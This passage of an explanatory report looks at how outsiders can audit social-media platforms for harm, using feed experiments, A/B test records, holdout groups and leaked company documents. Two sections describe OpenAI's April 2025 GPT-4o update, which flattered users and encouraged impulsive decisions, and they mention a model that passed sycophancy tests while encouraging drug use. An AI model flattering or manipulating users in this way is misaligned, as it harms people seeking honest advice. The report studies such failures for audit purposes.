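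Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to improve its image if it knew that researchers were studying it. They don't show that Meta did this, and they describe its emergency measures as an attempt to limit false claims of voter fraud. But without a log of changes, an outsider would have trouble telling whether a company made a change to respond to an emergency or to look better to researchers.

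#### Removing repeat offenders

In another paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (July 2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues filtered some participants' feeds to remove posts by sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This cut exposure to such sources by about 70% but had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, calls the Meta-backed study good science but warns against reading too much into it (University of Technology Sydney, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). Nearly 16,000 people took part for three months, and half of them had posts from untrustworthy sources removed from their feeds. On Facebook, they lost about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. The control group was again using a feed with the emergency changes.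 A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice. For COVID vaccines, Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading material the fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the material they did flag.

The researchers also found no effect among the heaviest consumers of this content, who are the most likely to be affected, but those estimates are less precise. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. If the volunteers resembled users in general, only about 400 of them belonged to this group, or 200 in each half of the experiment. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a comparison that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

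Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but all measurements came from Meta's systems. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it a model for future research.

### Experiments without the company's help

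Researchers can run an experiment without a platform's permission if it already lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, as X does. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The 4,965 people who finished included some who had to switch from the chronological feed to the ranked one and others who had to switch from ranked to chronological.

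| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 percentage points | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

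All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, except those on people's well-being and their hostility towards the other party. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the ranking off had no statistically significant effects.

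Gauthier and colleagues also asked some participants to install a browser add-on that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts, about 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

The researchers' main explanation for the asymmetry is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch the ranking off. Their chronological feed would then still reflect the earlier ranking. This could help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their experiment only switched the ranking off. It also means that an auditor who wants to know how a feed has affected people should, if possible, study new users or a holdout group like Twitter's, who have never had the ranked version.

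The asymmetry might also reflect who chose the chronological feed. It isn't the default, and the 24% of participants who had been using it were older and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose to avoid a ranked feed may also react to it differently. A lack of data is a less likely explanation, because about three times as many participants started on the ranked feed.

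Some experiments have taken people off the platform entirely. In one of Meta's 2020 experiments, researchers paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts, 27% of them for the six weeks before the election and the rest for one week. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivation reduced the net votes people reported for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. They suggest that leaving a platform can have political effects that switching off its ranking doesn't, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they have come to follow.

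The experiment shows that a ranking system can change people's opinions within weeks and that independent researchers can detect the change, though a move towards conservative opinions isn't in itself a harm. Because the researchers worked independently, they had a smaller sample and, for most participants, had to rely on people's word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers' knowledge.

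#### Reordering posts in the browser

X's switch only lets researchers compare two feeds that X already offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a ranking of their own in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser add-on intercepted the For You feed and sent it to their server, where a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence. If the model found at least four, the server moved the post far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, the server added such posts instead.

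The study included 1,256 people and lasted ten days, but the researchers altered the feeds only for the last seven. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. But the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but their emotions did not differ significantly from the control group's in the survey after the experiment.

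These results show that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's ranking favours such posts. Piccardi and colleagues think it probably does, because political posts get more engagement than other posts. But among political posts, hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones. Twitter users in a study by Milli and colleagues (2025) reported feeling angry or sad when they viewed political posts that the algorithm had recommended. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe such observational findings as suggestive, and they ran a much longer experiment to test for causal effects.

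An add-on changed the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election campaign. Researchers assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings for up to six months. One ranking favoured posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

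The reduction in hostility is small enough that Meta's experiments could easily have missed one like it. With 8,000 people in each group, as in the study of untrustworthy sources, the smallest effect researchers can reliably detect is about 0.045 standard deviations before statistical adjustments. Under the new rankings, people spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being.

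#### What a browser add-on can't change

Browser add-ons don't work in phone apps. Thorburn and colleagues cite estimates that phones account for more than 80% of social media use. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through its website, which made the experiment cleaner but less like ordinary use. Stray and colleagues recruited people who used the platforms on computers, but couldn't alter what they saw on their phones. If someone spent four fifths of their time in the app, the add-on could affect only a fifth of what they saw.

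The platform also chooses the posts that an add-on can rearrange. X's software narrows a much larger pool before anything reaches the browser, and the add-on used by Stray and colleagues received only the top 30 to 50 posts from each platform. Piccardi and colleagues could move hostile posts down, but to show people more of them, they had to take posts from other participants' feeds. Researchers can use an add-on to test whether a different order is better for users, but not to test how the feed would look if X gave its own system a different objective.

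On Bluesky, a smaller social network, researchers can avoid this problem by building the feeds themselves. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 supporters of the two main US parties to one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks in 2024. One imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, another was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*. This is strong evidence about the feed they built, but how far it applies to X or Facebook depends on how closely the imitation matches systems whose details those companies keep private.

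None of these experiments can measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. When ranking rewards outrage, people who want an audience have a reason to write more outraged posts, and the control group sees those posts too. A harm that affects both groups equally does not show up in the difference between their averages. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, partly because creators would adapt.

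The experiments also mostly measured political attitudes, which are slow to change, and several were open only to adults. They provide very little evidence about whether feeds keep teenagers awake or draw people back into gambling.

### Why advertisers' A/B tests aren't random

Platforms such as Meta and Google also let advertisers run their own A/B tests, but Braun and Schwartz (2024) show in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that these tests don't compare similar people. This is a problem for an outside auditor who hopes to use them as an inexpensive form of experimental access. The platform splits the audience at random into people who may see advertisement A and people who may see B, which makes the two halves comparable. Its algorithm then shows each advertisement to the people in its half who it expects will respond to that one, so the people who see A are no longer comparable to those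 who see B. Braun and Schwartz call this *divergent delivery*.

In 2018, researchers helping the city of Detroit recruit staff used Facebook's test tool to run 14 advertisements for three weeks, reaching 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers, but 47.4% of those who saw the advertisements for patrol officers. The researchers could see this difference only because Facebook reported results by sex. Correcting for sex wouldn't make the audiences comparable, because the algorithm also chooses people using information that Facebook doesn't disclose.

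Divergent delivery can make the worse advertisement look better. In an invented example, Braun and Schwartz divide an audience into "poets" and "quants" and test an advertisement that relies on words against one that relies on numbers.

| | Words advertisement | Numbers advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra responses per 100 poets | 12 | 8 |
| Extra responses per 100 quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are quants | 42% | 74% |
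| Extra responses per 100 viewers | 20 | 24 |

Suppose an advertiser tests an advertisement based on words against one based on numbers, and the users are either poets or quants. The words advertisement works better on both groups. But quants respond more than poets to either advertisement, and the algorithm shows the numbers advertisement mostly to quants, so that advertisement wins the test. The advertiser can't detect the error, because the platform doesn't reveal which users are poets and which are quants.

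Divergent delivery wasn't a problem for Imana and colleagues, who used paired job advertisements to test for discrimination in who saw each one. It becomes a source of error when an auditor wants to measure an advertisement's effect on people, such as whether a free bet leads them to gamble more than an ordinary betting advertisement does. If the platform shows the free bet to heavier gamblers, the auditor can't separate their habits from the effect of the offer.

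Some of these tools can reliably answer a narrower question, which is how an advertisement affects the sort of person the platform selects to see it. In Detroit, Facebook withheld each advertisement from a random subset of the people its algorithm had selected. Comparing them with the people who saw it gives a fair estimate of this effect. An auditor could use this method to study a single betting advertisement, but the advertiser gets only totals for broad groups, such as age and sex. In the Detroit test, Facebook measured what people did on the recruiters' own web page. A similar test of a betting advertisement might count sign-ups, but it wouldn't show how much money people later lost elsewhere.

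## What companies' logs show about interactions among tests

A company that tests its own product can avoid the divergent delivery that spoils advertisers' tests, because it randomly assigns who gets each change. Its experiment records should therefore be better evidence of harm than almost anything an outsider can collect. But each record covers one change, and the people in that test were usually getting several others at once. An auditor needs to know how often changes have different effects when combined, and how much a long series of small changes can add up to.

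### How one person ends up in many tests

If every test had its own users, each test would have few users and little statistical power. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would be limited to about a hundred tests at a time, according to Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2025) in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*. Large companies therefore put each person in many tests at once. Chan (2021), a former Facebook data scientist, recalls in *Embrace Overlapping A/B Tests and Avoid the Dangers of Isolating Experiments* that Facebook ran more than 10,000 tests simultaneously.

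The software typically assigns people to versions by *hashing*. It combines the user's ID with the test's name to produce a number that looks random. People with even numbers might get the current version, and everyone else the changed one. Someone who comes back tomorrow gets the same version. Because the calculation includes the test's name, a person's group in one test doesn't predict their group in another.

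Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) gives an example of two changes that can't be combined: one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns its background red. Engineers can keep such tests apart by putting them in the same *layer*, because a user can be in only one test per layer. The same user can still be in a test from every layer at once. On the shopping site that Abbasi and colleagues studied, visits lasted a few minutes on average. In 42% of visits, people encountered three or fewer changes from tests other than the one under study, and in 27% they encountered six or more.

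### How one change can alter another's effect

Suppose separate teams are testing the earlier example's extra notifications and autoplaying videos on teenagers. The cells give average minutes of sleep a night.

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notifications | 480 | 480 |
| Extra notifications | 480 | 420 |

Extra notifications don't reduce teenagers' sleep if autoplay is off, but they reduce it by 60 minutes if autoplay is on. The interaction effect is the difference between those two effects, (420 − 480) − (480 − 480) = −60 minutes. Without an interaction, the effects of two changes add up. *How To Run Many Tests At Once* (Vermeer, 2023) gives an example in which one change raises a metric by 5%, another raises it by 10%, and users who get both show a rise of 15%. Each team can then measure the effect of its own change correctly without accounting for the other team's.

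The two teams in the sleep example wouldn't normally see the whole table, because each compares only its own two groups. If both tests are evenly split, half of the teenagers with extra notifications also have autoplay, so they average 450 minutes of sleep against 480 for the rest. Both teams therefore measure a loss of 30 minutes. For any two evenly split tests on the same people, the two measured effects add up to the effect of launching both changes, so an auditor with both records could find the lost hour by adding the two losses.

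This stops working when the tests are small. If only 1% of teenagers get each change, hardly anyone has both. Each team would measure a loss of about 36 seconds, far too little to notice, and the full hour's loss would appear only after both changes had launched. So an auditor should check what share of users got each change before relying on a record that shows no harm.

### Too many combinations to check

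Ten tests with two versions each divide users among 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of versions. The shopping site's data covered 384 tests, which form 73,536 pairs (384 × 383 / 2), not counting groups of three or more tests.

Even a very large platform can have too few users to observe every combination of tests. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (2019) analyses 16 advertising campaigns that ran for three days on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site, and reached about 22 million users. Each campaign put 30% of users in its control group. With 16 campaigns, there are 65,536 possible combinations of treatment and control. If the site assigned people independently, the expected number of users in all 16 control groups was about 0.1, so there was probably no such user.

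Detecting an interaction also takes four times as many people as detecting a single change's effect of the same size. If N people take part in two evenly split tests, the estimated effect of one change has a variance of 4σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between two such effects. Each is measured on half of the people, so its variance is 8σ²/N, and the variance of the difference is the sum, 16σ²/N. An interaction half as large as the main effect would take 16 times as many people to detect.

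Checking every pair also requires a stricter standard of proof. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3,700 of the 73,536 pairs would appear to interact by chance alone. Dividing the 5% risk among all the pairs prevents this, but multiplies the required sample by a further 4.3 or so, to roughly 17 times that of a single test. The sleep study described earlier, with 320,000 people in each of two groups, would need about 11 million people in total to detect an interaction as large as the effect it was designed to detect.

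### Microsoft found almost none

Microsoft looked for interactions in four major products, each with hundreds of tests running every day on millions of users. These products belong to a part of the company that doesn't isolate tests from one another. For each product, analysts picked a single day and took every pair of tests running that day. They checked, for every metric, whether the effect of one change differed between people who had the other change and people who didn't.

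This gave hundreds of thousands of *p-values*, each the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two tests don't interact. If no tests interacted, 5% of the p-values would fall below 0.05, 0.1% below 0.001, and so on. The results for all four products were very close to that pattern. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the analysts found no interactions in three products. In the fourth, they found interactions in about one in 50,000 combinations of a metric and a pair of tests. They inspected these cases by hand and found none in which one change turned the other's significant gain into a significant loss.

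Microsoft adds that researchers at Meta reached a similar conclusion, but the article it cites is Chan's. Chan argues from experience that the worry is overblown, and wrote the article for a company that sells testing software.

### A shopping site seemed full of them

Abbasi and colleagues chose 27 tests that mattered to managers at a large online shop and followed them for four months. The data covered nearly 1.8 billion visits by more than 50 million people. For each of the 27, the researchers selected the 50 other tests whose changes most often occurred in the same visits. They checked whether encountering one of those changes altered the main test's effect on the chance that a visit ended in a purchase.

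The researchers used double machine learning. One model predicted whether a visit would end in a purchase, and another predicted whether the visitor would be in the group given the main test's change. Both models used the visitor's characteristics and the other changes the visitor encountered. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual purchases and group assignments, then estimated the test's effect from the remainders, letting the effect vary with each of the 50 other changes.

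On average, 21.4% of the 50 other tests had a statistically significant interaction with the main test. The modelled effect differed significantly from the ordinary estimate in 71% of the main tests. In 68% of the tests, the ordinary estimate was positive while the modelled one was either significantly negative or indistinguishable from zero, and the reverse happened in 14%.

### Why the two studies disagree

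| | Microsoft | Abbasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared | Every pair running on one day | 27 important tests, each with the 50 that overlapped it most |
| Period | One day per product | Four months |
| Correction for many comparisons | Yes | None described |
| Outcome | All of each product's metrics | Whether a visit ended in a purchase |
| Interactions found | None in three products, 0.002% of pair-metrics in the fourth | 21.4% of the comparisons |

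The lack of a correction for multiple comparisons explains some of the gap. Abbasi and colleagues made up to 1,350 comparisons (27 × 50) at the 5% threshold, so chance alone would produce about 68 significant results. They found roughly 290, about a quarter of which could be due to chance. A strict correction would probably have removed some real interactions too.

The choice of tests matters more. Microsoft's pairs included many that had little to do with each other, such as a change to the ranking of search results and one to the look of the page. Abbasi and colleagues picked the tests most likely to overlap in the same visit. Their 1,350 comparisons covered less than 2% of the possible pairs among 384 tests. If none of the remaining pairs interacted, the rate across the whole site would be about 0.4%. That is far below 21.4%, but still some 200 times Microsoft's highest figure.

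Microsoft's study was also less likely to notice weak interactions. It acknowledges that it could have missed a change that had a 10% effect in one group and an 11% effect in the other, but argues that such a gap rarely matters to a team deciding whether to launch. Its evidence also includes the overall distribution of p-values. If a sizeable share of the pairs had interacted moderately, small p-values would have been visibly too common, even if no single pair passed the threshold set by the strict correction. Microsoft's results are therefore good evidence that strong interactions were rare in those products, but they provide little evidence about weak ones.

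The studies also define the true effect differently. Abbasi and colleagues define it as the effect a change would have if no other test were running. An ordinary A/B test measures the average effect on people who may also have various other changes, and with proper randomisation it gives a fair estimate of that average. In simulations by Abbasi and colleagues, the ordinary and modelled estimates agreed as long as people's groups in different tests were uncorrelated, even when the interactions were strong. The estimates diverged when the researchers made the groups correlated, a correlation that correct hashing should prevent.

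One possible reason so many real estimates changed is that the researchers recorded which changes people encountered during a visit, and the test under study can affect this. If a better search page sends more shoppers to the checkout, more of them will encounter whatever the checkout team is testing. People who reach the checkout are also more likely to buy, so adjusting for what they encountered there could shift the estimate even if the two changes don't interact.

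*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes such a case at LinkedIn, where two notification tests overlapped. Only 4% of the first test's control group later entered the second test, compared with 21% of those who got the first test's change. Because such cases are possible, the 71% figure is weaker evidence than the 21.4%, and it doesn't measure the share of tests that misled the company. Abbasi and colleagues, who studied only one firm, themselves think such errors may have little effect on companies' decisions.

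An auditor who wants to know whether users were harmed needs the combined effect of the changes the company eventually launched, rather than either of these averages, because users experience those changes together.

### LinkedIn's method for estimating a combination

Hosseini developed a way to estimate such effects from tests that separate teams have already run. It sorts people by which tests reached them, since someone who never opens the page where a test is running can't be affected by it. With two tests, there are people whom only the first reached, people whom only the second reached, and people whom both reached. Within each group, the method compares those who got the combination of interest with those who got the current versions. It then averages the differences:

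effect = Σ (group's share of affected users × difference within the group)

Hosseini applied this to a page that leads people towards a paid subscription. A product team was running two tests on the page, one with four new versions of its message and the other with two new layouts. The analysis covered several million users, 58.5% of whom were in both tests.

| What Hosseini estimated | Change in the subscription metric |
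|---|---|
| Best new layout, ordinary analysis | +26.2% |
| Best new layout, with the current message | +48.6% |
| Best new message, ordinary analysis | +36.9% |
| Best new message, with the current layout | +62.3% |
| Both together | +96.0% |

The ordinary estimate for the layout, 26.2%, was an average over people who each had one of five messages. That mixture would not exist once the company chose a single message. The team launched both changes. Hosseini transformed the metric before publishing it, so the order of these results is more informative than their exact sizes.

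A simulation in the same paper bears more directly on harm. Two changes each reach a random 30% of users. The first raises a metric by 3 points and the second by 4, but the 9% of users who get both end up 3 points below where they started. When analysed separately, the changes appear to gain 1.5 and 2.5 points among the users they reach, so a company would launch both.

Hosseini ranks launching both changes as the worst option because the paper averages each option over only the people it reaches. Across all users, launching both gains an average of 0.21 × 3 + 0.21 × 4 − 0.09 × 3 = 1.2 points, and launching only the second gains 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points. A company that looked only at this overall average would have no reason to prefer either option, although launching both harms 9% of users and launching only the second harms nobody. To see that harm, an auditor would have to ask for the result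 among people who got both changes.

The method assumes that one change doesn't affect who enters the other test, which did happen with LinkedIn's notifications. An automatic check flagged this kind of problem in about 4% of the analyses Hosseini reviewed. The required sample also grows quickly with the number of tests. If ten tests each reach half of the users, Hosseini's formula implies that estimating the effect of launching all ten takes about 29 times as many affected users as a single test. If all ten reach everyone, it takes 512 times as many, because only one user in 1,024 gets all the changes and only one in 1,024 gets none.

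LinkedIn therefore runs the analysis only when someone asks for it. Checking every set of tests in advance would take too much computation, and Hosseini agrees with Microsoft that most interactions are small. Staff have found the tool useful for tracing unexplained losses. In one case, two tests showed a decline at the same time, and the analysis traced it mainly to a technical migration unrelated to either test.

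Buchholz, Stein and colleagues at Amazon Music warn in *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (2022) that simultaneous tests can lower engagement across a whole service even when every test is perfectly randomised. They propose a way to divide responsibility for such a drop among the teams. Their method starts from a drop the company has noticed in a metric it already watches, so it would not help with a harm that nobody measures.

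### Small changes that add up

Changes can also add up without interacting, as in the earlier example of 100 slightly harmful launches. If a company makes 200 launches that each raise the time people spend in an app by 0.1%, no single test would look alarming, but together they would raise that time by about 22% (1.001²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.22). Someone who used to spend an hour a day in the app would now spend 73 minutes. Whether this harms them depends on what they give up for it.

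Most single tests couldn't detect their share of the rise. If the standard deviation of daily use is as large as its average, a test needs 16 million people per group to detect an effect of 0.1%, according to the sample-size formula. A company would need only about 330 people with all the changes and 330 with none to detect the full 22% rise.

An auditor might estimate the total effect by adding up the results in the experiment records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that analysts commonly do this, assuming that effects add up, which is a reasonable approximation when they are small. The *winner's curse* is a more serious problem. Companies launch the changes that did well in tests, some of which did well by luck. Suppose a company tests 400 changes that do nothing, with a standard error of 0.1% in each test, and launches the roughly 200 with positive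 results. Its records will show an average gain of 0.08% per launch, or about 16% in all, although the true gain is zero. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that this bias persists however many tests a company runs, as long as each has a limited sample.

The same selection can hide harm if a company blocks changes that appear to hurt users. Suppose 1,000 proposed changes would each lower well-being by 0.1%, and each test again has a standard error of 0.1%. By chance, about 159 of the tests would show no drop. If the company launched only those changes, the measured effects would average a gain of about 0.05% per launch, but the launches would actually lower well-being by about 15% in total. An auditor who added up the measured effects would wrongly conclude that the launches had raised well-being.

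Noisy tests make this worse, because a rule that blocks only statistically significant harm is easier to pass with a small sample. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that companies decide whether to block a launch based on its expected loss, accounting for the uncertainty of the estimate. A team would then gain nothing by submitting a test too small to detect damage. Under the proposal, a central board would set the acceptable loss and decide how to weigh metrics against each other.

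### What a holdout group reveals

A holdout group avoids the winner's curse because the company measures the total effect afresh instead of adding up the results it used to choose the winners. The new measurement also includes any interactions among the launched changes. On a platform with a billion users, a 0.5% holdout group would contain five million people. That's enough to detect the harm described earlier, which affects only 1% of users and takes 640,000 people per group to find. But the comparison wouldn't show which launch was responsible.

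A long test can also reverse the result of a short one. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. At first, these users seemed more satisfied but used the app less. The team suspected that satisfied people would eventually use the app more, so it ran the experiment for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others. A company that stopped after a few weeks would have concluded that frequent notifications were good for business and kept sending them. The experiment tested a single policy, so it is stronger evidence for the value of waiting than for the combined effect of many launches.

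Facebook has also kept a random 0.5% of its users free of advertisements in their news feeds. By 2022 this group had existed for more than nine years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used it to study whether advertisements made people value Facebook less. The study surveyed 53,083 users with and without advertisements, and measured how much they valued Facebook by offering them money to deactivate their accounts. The offers were designed so that answering honestly was in users' interest. The two groups' valuations did not differ significantly.

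Four of the study's seven authors worked at Meta, and Kellogg Insight quotes one of the others, Nils Wernerfelt, as saying that an academic couldn't have done it alone. The sample was large enough that a big average difference is unlikely, but the price someone would accept to give up Facebook is an imperfect measure of how well they are doing. A person who can't stop using it might ask for a high price, and one who lost money to a fraudulent advertisement might value the service as much as before. The study also can't show what nine years of changes to the ranking did to people, because the group differed from other users only in its advertisements.

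A *universal holdout* would come closer, by keeping some users off every new change for a time. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) proposes one for social media, because platforms make thousands of changes at once. The proposal would also give outsiders the results of individual tests, including measures of harm. Ordinary health measures may respond too slowly for a short test, so the paper suggests tracking earlier signs, such as risky behaviour, that predict later illness.

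### Nobody has published the test that matters most

No published study appears to have measured whether simultaneous tests interact to damage users' health, sleep or finances. Abbasi and colleagues measured purchases, Hosseini measured subscriptions and the JD.com study measured page visits. Microsoft found that strong interactions are rare, but it used its products' own metrics, and the finding may not hold for harm. For example, two changes could each keep a teenager online for 20 minutes longer and together keep her online for 40, which means they don't interact in their effect on viewing time. Either change alone might do little damage, but both together could cut into the sleep she needs.

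The nearest thing to a documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes may have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

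This account comes from OpenAI itself, and it doesn't include a measurement of the interaction or of how many people were harmed. OpenAI had tested the combined model before releasing it. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company's other automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results. An auditor who received only the A/B test results would have had no more reason to object than OpenAI did.

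## What leaked, litigated and published company records show

OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update a few days after withdrawing it. Most internal records that outsiders have seen, however, became public through leaks or lawsuits, against the companies' wishes. In some of these cases the company had never measured the harm, while in others its staff had evidence of harm years before the public heard about it.

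### The chatbot that passed its tests

Before launching an update, OpenAI tested it with automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, hands-on use by experienced staff and a small A/B test. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how people used the model. OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse, whereas flattery can harm people who ask for advice in good faith.

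These metrics tend to improve when people like what they read, and people often like flattery. If a user describes an impulsive plan to quit a job, an answer that praises the plan may earn a thumbs up, and any regret will come after the test has ended. A bigger A/B test would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

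OpenAI began releasing the new version of the model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could tell from early use and users' comments that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

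OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made their work part of the launch process. The expert testers weren't specifically looking for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

An outside auditor could have run the missing test with few resources. The auditor could have written questions in which a user proposes an unwise plan, put them to the old and new models, and counted how often each model endorsed the plan. If the old model did so 10% of the time and the new one 20%, about 200 questions per model would be enough to detect the difference, by the sample-size formula. The auditor would have needed only black-box access to the new model before its launch, not its weights or any user's data.

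The auditor would also have needed to know that there was something to test. OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Someone at the company would also have had to act on the result. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers' hands-on checks, which he and OpenAI call "vibe checks" (Willison 2025). The company might have taken a measured doubling of bad endorsements more seriously than the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off.

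This kind of test would probably have worked because the update made the model noticeably more flattering in general. It might not have caught the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which passed standard sycophancy tests but encouraged drug use among 2% of its simulated users.

It's much harder to find out what the update did to people. Almost everyone got it within two days, so the only comparison is between the two groups in the earlier A/B test, and only OpenAI knows who was in them. Following up those users could have shown whether people with the new model made worse decisions, although a small test would reveal only large effects.

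OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers could report problems early.

### Facebook's tests on reshared posts

Facebook employees measured some of the harm that worried them. One of the company's main growth metrics, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), gave weight to posts that people had reshared. *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (Lubin and Iyer, 2023) describes leaked documents, published by the news site Gizmodo, about tests of that weighting. Ravi Iyer worked at Meta for more than four years.

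In 2021 a Facebook team tested three ways of reducing the influence of reshared posts to see which would best slow the spread of inflammatory posts in countries such as Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. According to the documents, all three had "proven effects on misinformation". A separate document reports that one of them, "replacing downstream value", had cut misinformation on health and civic topics by 7–12%.

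"Downstream value" presumably means the engagement a post will attract after people reshare it. Suppose a calm post is likely to get 25 reactions from the people who see it first and none after that, and an alarming post 10 at first and another 30 from people who see it reshared. A feed that counts all of these reactions will rank the alarming post higher, by 40 to 25, while a feed that ignores what happens after resharing will rank the calm post higher, by 25 to 10.

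A cut of 7–12% would be hard for any one user to notice. For a user who saw three false posts a day, about the number that filtering removed in the 2020 study of untrustworthy sources, it would remove about one every three to five days. Across a billion such users, it would still prevent at least 200 million views of false posts every day.

The overall results of the three-way test never became public. But Lubin and Iyer report that Facebook eventually reduced the weight of reshared posts in MSI, and removed it entirely for political posts. This measurably reduced bullying, misinformation, graphic content and angry reactions. The downsides are harder to tell. Lubin and Iyer quote a result in which users were "logging onto the platform .18% less" as an example of the downsides that teams weigh against such benefits, but they don't connect it to the reshare tests.

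An outsider would have had little chance of finding this out. Researchers with simulated accounts could have counted false posts, but they wouldn't have known that a test was running or which accounts were in which group. The internal test also addresses the platforms' argument that they reflect trends in society and don't cause them, which outside evidence usually can't do. Facebook assigned users at random, so both groups came from the same society and a difference between them could be attributed to the change in ranking.

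Even so, the test wouldn't have shown whether Facebook made violence more likely. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content" and growth metrics, but not how many people were hurt. Randomly assigning users to different feeds wouldn't have shown it either, because a riot endangers everyone in a town, whichever feed they have. Facebook would have had to change the feed in only some districts and compare the violence there with that in the others. An outside auditor could have supplied records of violence but would have needed Facebook to change the feed.

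### A week without Facebook

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports the allegation that Meta shut the research down after finding that its products harmed users' mental health. According to the court filing, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. Meta didn't publish the findings, and the plaintiffs accuse it of lying to Congress about what it knew.

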